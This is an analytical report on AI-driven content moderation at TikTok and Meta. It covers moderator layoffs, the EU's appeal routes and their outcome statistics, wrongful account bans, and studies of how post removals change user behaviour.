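The tribunal does not appear to have ruled on either claim by early December 2026. In mid-November, Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the workers were still fighting their dismissal. One of them, Lynda Ouazar, also a claimant in the second case, called moderators the platform's "front line".

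### How much of the work went to AI

The dismissed moderators doubt that AI is replacing them. Julio Miguel Franco, who moderated in London, accuses TikTok of moving the jobs to countries where it can pay people less. TikTok's internal messages about Dublin partly support this. The company planned to split the work among its offices in other countries, outside vendors, automated systems and the new roles in Dublin. One Dublin employee saw much more use of AI at work but didn't think it was the main reason for the cuts.

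TikTok's worldwide removal figures are more consistent with AI replacing moderators than with the work moving abroad. Removals that TikTok doesn't count as automated fell sharply in early 2026, just after the London team left. A video removed by a moderator in a cheaper country would still count as a human removal, so moving the work abroad can't explain the fall. Unless TikTok changed how it counts, software took over many of these decisions. The figures leave out videos that moderators checked and left up, and much of that work may have moved abroad.

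Job cuts at Meta's contractors have affected people who check AI output as well as people who moderate posts. In April 2026 Covalen, one of these contractors, put about 720 more jobs at risk, according to RTÉ's *Covalen informs Government of threatened job cuts* (2026). About 500 of those jobs belonged to data annotators who check whether material generated by Meta's AI breaks the company's rules, according to a *WIRED* report cited in Developments Today's *The hidden workforce behind AI systems*. Covalen told the workers in a short video meeting, and one employee said that nobody could ask questions.

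Contract workers have little protection when AI replaces their work. Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin of the Communications Workers' Union, which represents some of them, said they could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition", as RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* (2026) reports. The union also wants Meta to drop the six-month "cooling-off" period before workers can take jobs with its other vendors, according to The Journal. That rule keeps people out of the jobs that best match their experience.

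### What Meta's employees told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published interviews with several unnamed Meta employees, who described moderation by "skeleton teams" after layoffs. Dupré writes that some of these teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. The cuts were larger according to the *Guardian* passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, with some teams losing half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

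The employees reported errors with nuance and with languages other than English, and said that users now find mistakes harder to fix, even when they know someone at Meta. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24.com, reports that some staff suggested opaque AI makes contentious decisions easier to hide. It also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though these counts don't show how many takedowns were wrong.

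Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of political bias are baseless. It cited its test results and said users can appeal. The statement, as Dupré quotes it, doesn't address the size of the teams.

Anonymous employees are good witnesses to some of this, because they know whether a team still exists, how many colleagues have left and whether anyone answers their messages. Meta could easily disprove a false claim about staffing. Employees who fear losing their jobs have good reason not to give their names, so anonymity alone doesn't make them unreliable.

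Staff accounts are much weaker evidence about error rates. Staff hear about the mistakes that users and colleagues complain about, but not about the posts a model gets right. An employee who sees 50 bad removals a week can't tell from them whether human moderators would have made 40 or 60. The *Guardian* also chose whom to quote, and people who disliked the change may have been more willing to talk. Its report and the *Financial Times* report from June agree on wrongful removals, but they may share sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

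Their complaint about languages is more plausible than a general impression because open moderation models also perform poorly in Arabic and Hindi. Meta could answer it by publishing error rates for each language from before and after the change. In the EU, the moderator counts in the DSA reports should eventually show the staffing cuts.

### The work that remains

Meta expects people to design, train and evaluate its AI systems and to make the most complex decisions. TikTok's new London team, however, may be doing much the same work as the analysts it replaced. According to Foxglove, the team's job description was almost identical to the old one apart from an "AI element", and the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools.

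Labelling and checking AI doesn't give moderators much job security either. Covalen's annotators were doing this work when they lost their jobs. In the first round of cuts, the company mainly redeployed long-serving staff and speakers of European languages that were in demand, according to *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

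A platform that automates most of its reviews still needs people to find the models' mistakes. Suppose models decide 900,000 of a million daily review requests and moderators recheck a random 2% of those decisions. Those 18,000 daily checks are enough to measure the average error rate, but a language that accounts for one request in a thousand would get only 18, spread over every rule. Platforms can recheck a larger share of decisions in such languages, but they need moderators who speak them. Dismissing those moderators saves little money and can leave the models' mistakes in those languages undiscovered for a long time.

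The cases left to moderators are likely to be harder, since models handle the repetitive ones first. The old speed targets would be poorly suited to posts that the models couldn't settle. London moderators sometimes had as little as six seconds to judge a video, according to Foxglove.

### Less exposure, fewer jobs

Automation could spare many people from disturbing work. Aswad and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, list this among the main benefits of Meta's plan, if it works. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur on the awkward position of critics who object both when moderation traumatises people and when AI takes their jobs.

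Moderators who stay could see more or fewer graphic posts, depending on which posts the models handle. Suppose 100 moderators each review 1,000 posts a day, including 50 graphic ones, so the team reviews 5,000 graphic posts and 95,000 others. The remaining moderators will see fewer graphic posts when models handle a larger share of the graphic posts than of the others, and more when models handle a smaller share, assuming each person still reviews 1,000 posts a day.

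| | Posts left for people | Moderators needed | Graphic posts per moderator per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Models take 50% of graphic posts, 90% of others | 12,000 | 12 | About 208 |
| Models take 98% of graphic posts, 90% of others | 9,600 | About 10 | About 10 |

In the second row, moderators together see half as many graphic posts as before, but each remaining moderator sees four times as many. Meta's plan to automate repetitive graphic reviews suggests an outcome closer to the third row. Its plan to have people keep handling reports to police suggests the opposite, since those cases can involve the worst material. Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have published how much graphic content its moderators see each day, so outsiders can't tell which is happening.

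Moving the work abroad leaves total exposure unchanged, because the same videos go to moderators who usually earn less and may have less access to treatment.

Dismissed moderators stop seeing harmful material, but dismissal does not cure any illness they already have, and they can lose their employer's counselling. Their demands suggest that many would rather have a safer job than no job. Foxglove reports that London moderators suffered headaches, vertigo and memory loss, yet they organised a union to improve the work and are now asking a tribunal to reinstate them. Some of those who did not sue may have been glad to leave. In Dublin, one employee said that many had taken the severance package because the job was so stressful and unstable.

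That package pays one month's salary for each year of service plus one extra month, so someone with five years at TikTok would get six months' pay. In return, the worker agrees not to bring any claim against the company or make data protection requests, which let people see the records an employer holds about them. If such a waiver holds up in court, a moderator who falls ill a year later could be unable to bring a claim.

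## How users appeal, and how often they win

Very few people who appeal against a moderation decision get past the platform's own complaint system.

### From the notice to the courts

Users start an appeal from the platform's notice of its decision. In the EU this notice is the statement of reasons, but elsewhere it can give much less explanation. When Meta closed the Facebook account of Jasmine Ault of Toronto in September 2026, it told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News.

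On Meta's platforms, a removal can also add a strike to the account. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the first strike usually brings a warning, later ones block features such as livestreaming, and Meta disables an account that reaches a set number. Strikes expire after a year. A single violation is enough to disable an account if Meta considers it severe, as with child sexual exploitation. A user who doesn't contest a wrongful removal may therefore be closer to losing the account.

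The next step is the platform's internal complaint system. In the EU, both the person who posted and people who reported the post can use it, as heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* notes. On Meta's platforms, users log in and request a review before a deadline, according to TechRound. Meta says it can't restore accounts it disabled for severe violations.

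| Stage | Who can use it | Must a person decide? | Does it bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | – | No | – |
| Internal complaint | Everyone on Meta's platforms; a legal right in the EU | In the EU, software alone may not decide | Yes |
| Out-of-court dispute body | People in the EU | The body's experts review the post, if the platform sends it | No |
| Oversight Board | Meta's users, about posts only | Yes, Board members | Yes |
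| Court | Anyone, subject to local law | Yes, a judge | Yes |

A moderator who approved a software recommendation every few seconds would arguably satisfy the EU rule on internal complaints. In March 2026, Meta promised that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The promise applies worldwide, but outside the EU it is only company policy.

### The 50 million reversals

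In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million in total or about 68,000 a day, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The Commission gives no total for the decisions that platforms took in those two years, but the transparency database allows a rough estimate. In September 2026, platforms of all kinds, including online shops, were filing 3.8 billion statements every 180 days. At that rate they would have taken about 15 billion decisions in two years, so users appealed about 1% and won reversals of 0.3%. The eight largest social platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, which would make 2.5 billion in two years. If every appeal had concerned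 those eight, users would have appealed 6.5% of decisions and won reversals of 2%. Both estimates are imprecise because filing volumes change and some platforms file far too few statements, but in both, users left more than nine in ten decisions uncontested.

Most reversals presumably correct mistakes, though a platform can also restore a post out of leniency. The eight social platforms' own precision figures imply that they made about 29 million mistakes in the second half of 2025, while reversals across all platforms averaged about 12 million per half-year. Even if every one of those reversals had corrected a mistake by the eight, more than half of their mistakes would still stand.

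### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies, handles users' disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube free of charge. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, staff first check that the dispute falls within the Centre's remit. The Centre doesn't handle disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Staff then ask the platform to send the post. If it does, experts judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the post doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging the post.

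That year the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and could handle about 12,400 of them. It made about 10,200 decisions, on average 65 days after the user complained.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform sent nothing, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

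When the Centre saw the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. About three quarters of those cases came from people who wanted a post taken down. People trying to get content restored won less often.

| Type of dispute | Cases where the Centre saw the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
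| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Results also varied by rule. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% of those about misinformation. Users appealing removals did best under the rules on restricted goods, winning 65 of 100 cases. They won 111 of 229 cases over nudity. In one of those wins, Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the Czech photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained.

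Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as victories. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) reports that more than three quarters of some 1,500 decisions in the Centre's first ten months went against the platform. That figure probably includes defaults too, so it shouldn't be compared with the 59%.

A default decision is of little use to the user who gets it, because the Centre's decisions don't bind the platform, and a platform that wouldn't send the post has little reason to restore the account. About 5,000 of the 7,378 default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, or send only the user's profile description.

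Platforms may not act even on a decision on the merits. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, won 68% of more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, but the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted. It gets no consistent information about what platforms do after its decisions, so the number of its 1,714 reversals that led a platform to restore or remove a post is unknown.

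### Why the rates say little about moderation as a whole

An overturn rate depends on who chooses to appeal as well as on how often the platform is wrong. For example, two imaginary platforms might each remove 1,000 posts and have reviewers who decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 200 |
| Authors of those posts who appeal | 20 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
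| Authors of rule-breaking posts who appeal | 38 (4%) | 80 (10%) |
| Overturn rate | 20 of 58 (34%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as platform A, but their overturn rates are almost the same. If platform A made its appeal form harder to find, so that only the angriest of its wrongly treated users still appealed, its overturn rate would probably rise even though its removals had not changed.

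The cases that reach the dispute bodies are much more heavily selected. Platforms turned down roughly 58 million internal appeals a year, and Appeals Centre Europe received 12,400 disputes it could handle, about one for every 4,700 rejections. The people who filed them had heard of the Centre and thought their case worth the trouble. The Centre complains that platforms do too little to tell users about it. The three civil society groups, which specialise in hate speech and presumably pick strong cases, supplied nearly half of the reviewed disputes about posts left up. Without their cases, the overturn rate for those disputes would fall from 63% to about 58%.

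The platform largely determines which suspensions the Centre judges, because the Centre can rule only on cases for which it receives the content. Meta may find it easiest to send the post when a single serious violation caused the ban, and those bans are more likely to be right. If so, the 35% is too low for suspensions in general. Many of the missing cases may also have no offending post, because most of the suspensions that users brought to the Centre rested on rules about accounts, which cover behaviour as well as posts. Asking for the last post that broke the rules may be the wrong request in those cases, and the best practices that regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are now negotiating would then need to say what the platform should send instead.

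### The Oversight Board and the courts

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, which gives the Board a power that the EU's dispute bodies lack. But the Board picks the cases it hears, and its charter doesn't let it take appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

In June 2026, the Board made its first ruling on a permanent ban, in a case Meta had referred to it. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times in a year, but the account didn't have enough strikes to trigger a ban. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the ban and criticised the delay.

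The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, largely from people who had lost accounts. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said hackers had used their accounts, or that they had paid for Meta's verified service to reach a support agent but got no useful help. Because the comments came from people with a grievance, they can't show how common wrongful bans are. The Board asked for detailed reasons, a chance for users to explain their appeal in writing, and priority for human review in borderline cases. Michael McConnell, a Board member, described the appeal mechanisms as "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to a summary of Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026).

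Courts can order platforms to make changes that the Board can only recommend. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. Federal prosecutors also filed a civil suit over arbitrary blocks and restrictions. Few users have a president's legal resources, though, and a lawsuit may cost an ordinary user more than the account is worth.

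### Wrongful bans at Meta

The wave of complaints about account bans began around May 2025. The Daily Wire, a US news site, reports that Meta's systems disabled clusters of accounts overnight and flagged pictures of cars, family photos and art as child sexual exploitation. It connects the bans to new AI models that Meta reportedly introduced that month.

By August 2025, Meta had banned 600,000 accounts that it linked to predatory behaviour, as part of a campaign to protect teenagers. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) describes a children's gym in Santa Barbara that was caught up in the bans. The gym's appeals failed, but Meta restored its accounts and admitted the mistake after a television station took up the case. If even 1% of the 600,000 bans were mistakes, Meta wrongly linked 6,000 accounts to predatory behaviour.

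A human reviewer doesn't always correct a mistake. Slashdot quotes a BBC report from August 2025 on a man who spent a month appealing against his Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a moderator had double-checked his account in June and concluded that he had broken a rule, but Instagram restored it at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, this time on Facebook too. In the same report, Instagram restored a woman's dress shop account after the BBC's questions, then suspended her personal account five minutes later.

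*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several similar cases that *The New York Times* described in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

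Hanson lives in the EU, so Meta owed her a statement of the facts it relied on. The reply she got was also misleading at best. Meta may have had no further review to offer, but she could still go to a dispute body or a court.

Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, without success until the *Times* stepped in. Hijacked accounts may be a sizeable part of the problem. The attack through Meta's support chatbot alone hit 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin, whose figure is higher than earlier reports gave.

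Meta repeated to the *Times* its claim that its new tools make fewer mistakes than people, and said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) specifies that these were older AI moderation tools. If so, the five cases are evidence against automated enforcement at Meta, which was still using the old tools in some of them as late as March 2026, but not against the new language models. Meta's answer also addresses only the bans, while Hanson's and Rodney's main difficulty was that they couldn't get a wrong decision corrected. Making the first decision with a more accurate model would not help the people whose cases it still gets wrong.

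Meta says people handle these decisions, according to Notebookcheck, but users often believe that no human looked at their appeal. The Daily Wire reports that one Instagram user had her appeal rejected in six minutes. Ault, the Toronto woman, learned within minutes of appealing that Meta had closed her case, and after that she could reach only chatbots. Moderators commonly judge a post in under 30 seconds, so a fast reply doesn't prove that the decision was automated. But it does suggest that nobody spent long on Ault's 20-year-old Facebook profile. Meta could settle the question by telling each user whether a person made the decision, as the EU already requires when software decides on a formal notice of illegal content.

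An accusation of child exploitation leaves the fewest ways to appeal. Meta considers one violation enough for a ban and says it can't restore such accounts. The Oversight Board can't hear the user's appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material. People in the EU can still complain to Meta, go to court, and possibly use another certified dispute body. Elsewhere, contacting a journalist may be the best hope, because accounts that get public attention are restored faster. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that the account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators remained locked out for several hours.

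Nobody outside Meta knows how many bans are wrong. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals, but a signature doesn't show that a ban was mistaken. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. People who report to Repro Uncensored are more likely to share its concerns, so its count can't show whether Meta bans other users less often.

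### Meta's commitments to the European Commission

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made legally binding a set of commitments by Meta on how people in the EU report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and how they challenge moderation decisions. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta was breaking the law on both points.

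Most of the changes are about reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

- People will reach the form for illegal content in two clicks, where they used to need between 11 and 20.
- Meta will fill in the web address of the post and the name of a signed-in user.
- People will choose a category such as fraud or illegal goods and won't have to give a legal explanation.
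- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules.
- It will drop "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts to consult a lawyer first.

Meta will add a text box to its appeals process where users can explain their complaint, and will let them attach up to three files. The Commission found that until now users could do neither. With these changes, the woman in Spain whose post quoted a slur to condemn it could explain that in one sentence. Hanson could attach proof of her teaching business, and someone in Rodney's position could show that hackers had taken over the account.

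This helps only if someone reads the explanation. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou, the founder of Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to say who will check the evidence and what part software will play. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Ströbele Romero doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough in disputed suspensions. Easier reporting could even increase wrongful removals if Meta receives more notices and software decides most of them.

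By accepting the commitments, the Commission spared Meta a possible fine on these points. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant, and that it can open new proceedings. It is still investigating deceptive advertising, disinformation and the visibility of political posts. It has no open case on how Meta moderates content or handles complaints.

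## What moderation does to users' behaviour, speech and safety

Most people whose posts a platform removes never appeal, so moderation mainly affects what they do next. They may follow the rules more closely, post less or spell words in ways the software misses. Users who never lose a post still see whatever the platform leaves up. Researchers have good causal evidence on what people do after a removal, but know much less about the posts people decide not to write and the harm from violations that stay online.

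### Comments just above and below a threshold

The effect of removing posts can't be measured by comparing users who had posts removed with users who had none removed. People who post threats have more posts removed than others, and they would probably keep posting more threats even if the platform deleted nothing. An experiment that deleted rule-breaking posts at random would solve this problem, but it would deliberately leave up threats that could hurt someone.

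*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) bases its method on the score thresholds in Facebook's moderation software. A classifier scores each comment against the rule on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless people choose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the person who wrote it.

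Facebook deletes comments that score just over its deletion threshold much more often than comments that score just under it, though the two kinds are almost the same. Which side a borderline comment falls on is close to chance, so any later difference between the two groups of commenters probably comes from the deletion. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

The threshold doesn't settle every case. Facebook deletes some comments below it after users report them, and other systems prevent the deletion of some comments above it. The researchers therefore divide the jump in later behaviour by the jump in deletions:

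effect of deletion = (later violations just above − later violations just below) ÷ (share deleted just above − share deleted just below)

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of the comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above. In the following week, authors just below the threshold have another 0.23 comments hidden or deleted on average, and authors just above have 0.17. The difference is 0.06. Crossing the threshold changes the outcome for only half of the comments, so the effect of a deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments.

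The method requires that authors can't aim for a score just under the threshold, which is plausible because they don't see their scores. It also requires that crossing the threshold affects authors only through the deletion.

The team used 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in English between June and August 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta. For each user, they took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, giving more weight to comments that scored closer to it. They did the same for each thread (all the comments under one post).

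| Effect of deleting a comment | Average just below the threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days: comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days: posts and comments written | 13 | −4.6 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments written | 27.7 | −13.2 |

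Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' rule-breaking in the next week and cut their posting by about a third. Some of the improvement came from their posting less, as violations per 100 posts and comments fell only from about 1.8 to 1.3.

Over four weeks, first-time offenders had 0.19 fewer violations. They also wrote about two fewer posts and comments, but the 95% confidence interval ran from ten fewer to six more. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The first conclusion has good support, but the second is less certain because the interval is also consistent with a lasting fall in posting.

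In short threads, deletion also led to 0.88 fewer violations by participants other than the original author. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5, but it suggests that one threatening comment can draw others. The team found no clear effect in longer threads, where people are less likely to notice any single comment.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author or its thread, even though the study had more than four times as many first-time offenders at the hiding threshold as at the deletion threshold. One possible reason is that Facebook warns authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. Another is that comments at the hiding threshold were milder. The study can't separate the two explanations.

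These results apply to borderline comments. They don't show what happens after Facebook deletes an obvious threat or an obvious joke. Some of the borderline comments were probably harmless, so the fall in posting includes people who had done nothing wrong. The study also counts violations by what Facebook's systems hid or deleted, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would appear to have stopped making them.

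### Explanations, prompts and filters

If warnings change behaviour because people learn a rule, better explanations should help more. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers moderate most communities. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so moderators need not write each one themselves. But the study had no cutoff that would let it compare otherwise similar users. Moderators may have explained removals mostly to people who seemed willing to learn, and those people might have improved anyway.

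According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), people can clear the strike from a first, less serious violation by completing a short course about the rule. Nearly half of those who answered a question from Meta said they "didn't know the rule". But people with a strike have a reason to say this, and the figures don't measure whether they broke fewer rules afterwards.

Platforms can also step in before a post appears. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter, now X, in which some users saw a message inviting them to reconsider drafts that software had flagged as offensive. They posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no message, partly because they reworded or abandoned the flagged drafts and partly because they wrote fewer offensive tweets later. Since users still decide whether to post, a wrong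 flag delays a tweet by a few seconds but doesn't block it.

The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán tested removal more directly by reporting a random selection of hateful tweets, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who posted the tweets didn't become less active or less likely to post hate again, which differs from the Facebook result, but the people the tweets attacked became more active. A report only raises the chance of removal, so an effect on the users who posted the tweets would be harder to detect in this experiment than at Facebook's threshold. Most studies don't measure the benefit to the targets of abuse, who may speak more when a platform acts on it.

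In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave volunteers a browser extension that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them for six weeks. People in that group wrote less of it themselves, but they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so a platform that filters more strictly may lose money.

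*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed who saw offensive content but not how users behaved. This matches the finding that hiding comments on Facebook had no clear effect. The browser study's result differs, possibly because it covered bigger platforms or because its participants had chosen to install an extension. Even without changing behaviour, filtering protects the people who would otherwise have seen the content.

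### Posts that people reword or never publish

Platforms' removal records don't include posts that users decided not to publish. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% typed something at least once and then didn't post it. But people abandon posts for many reasons, including embarrassment and worry about what relatives will think, so the 71% doesn't measure the effect of moderation.

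The fall of 4.6 posts and comments in the week after a deletion is better evidence of a chilling effect, because the threshold comparison isolates the cause. But the comparison covers only people Facebook had just warned, so it would miss someone who stops writing about a war after seeing a friend lose an account.

Other users keep posting but change their wording or spelling, for example by writing "unalive" for "kill" or replacing letters with symbols. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users switched to misspelled versions, which grew more elaborate over time. Participation was higher around the misspelled tags than around the originals. The restrictions may have pushed the most committed users into separate groups, or those users may have been the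 most willing to adapt.

Coded spelling also affects harmless posts. A charity that writes about suicide prevention may avoid the word "suicide" because its staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that software will show the post to fewer people. People searching for help then have more trouble finding it.

Beliefs about shadow-banning are hard to check because the post stays up and its author sees nothing unusual. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadow-banned them. A post can also lose its audience because the recommender system changed or because people found it dull. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. In the EU, platforms must send a statement of reasons when they demote a post for breaking a rule, which should let some users confirm that they were demoted and challenge the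 decision.

Surveys about who loses posts rely on what users report. Haimson and colleagues (2021) found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people in the United States reported more removals of posts and accounts than other users did. Conservatives described losing posts that platforms had treated as offensive, as misinformation or as hate speech. Transgender participants often said that platforms had removed their posts as "adult" although the posts followed the rules. Black participants often described losing posts about racism and racial justice.

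All three groups may have reported accurately, but the survey can't show how often each group broke the rules or how many removals were mistakes. For Black users, tests of classifiers on dialect and reclaimed slurs give a separate reason to suspect mistakes.

### Meta's January 2025 change

In January 2025 Meta decided to enforce its rules less, which gives researchers something close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control changes the conditions they want to study. Meta's software had previously searched for violations of nearly all its rules. The company then focused that search on illegal content and serious violations, and relied more on users' reports for lesser ones.

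According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. To reduce errors, it then turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

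Unless the software gets better at telling which posts break the rules, raising the threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but increases missed violations. Meta acknowledges this trade-off, writing that narrow enforcement risks missing violations and broad enforcement risks "subjecting too many people to frustrating enforcement actions".

Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its next report put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Removals also fell. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, actions against hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

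SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Some arithmetic supports this. If 15% of removals were mistakes before the change and 10% were afterwards, the lower error rate alone would cut mistakes by a third. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have to make more than 60% fewer removals. The 10% is close to Meta's worldwide figure for late 2025. The American rate may have been lower, in which case removals would not have had to fall as much.

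Worldwide precision has since improved a little, according to Meta. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, it rose from more than 90% to about 91% on Facebook and from 87% to about 92% on Instagram. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

The other half of the trade-off should appear in prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Prevalence barely changed for most rules, and the main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

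| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and review methods for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
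| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

At the end of 2024, about one in 1,500 Facebook views was of violent or graphic content that broke the rules. By mid-2026, it was about one in 500. Meta has attributed part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to its effort to reduce moderation mistakes. The company had no reason to exaggerate this, so its statement is the best evidence that reducing mistakes let more of this content through. The later figures are harder to interpret because labellers began judging samples differently in the third quarter of 2025, so the numbers before and after aren't directly comparable.

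Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. A rise of a hundredth of a percentage point in one quarter isn't enough to tell whether Meta's new policy or a temporary spike caused it, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* presented the increases in both categories as results of the policy.

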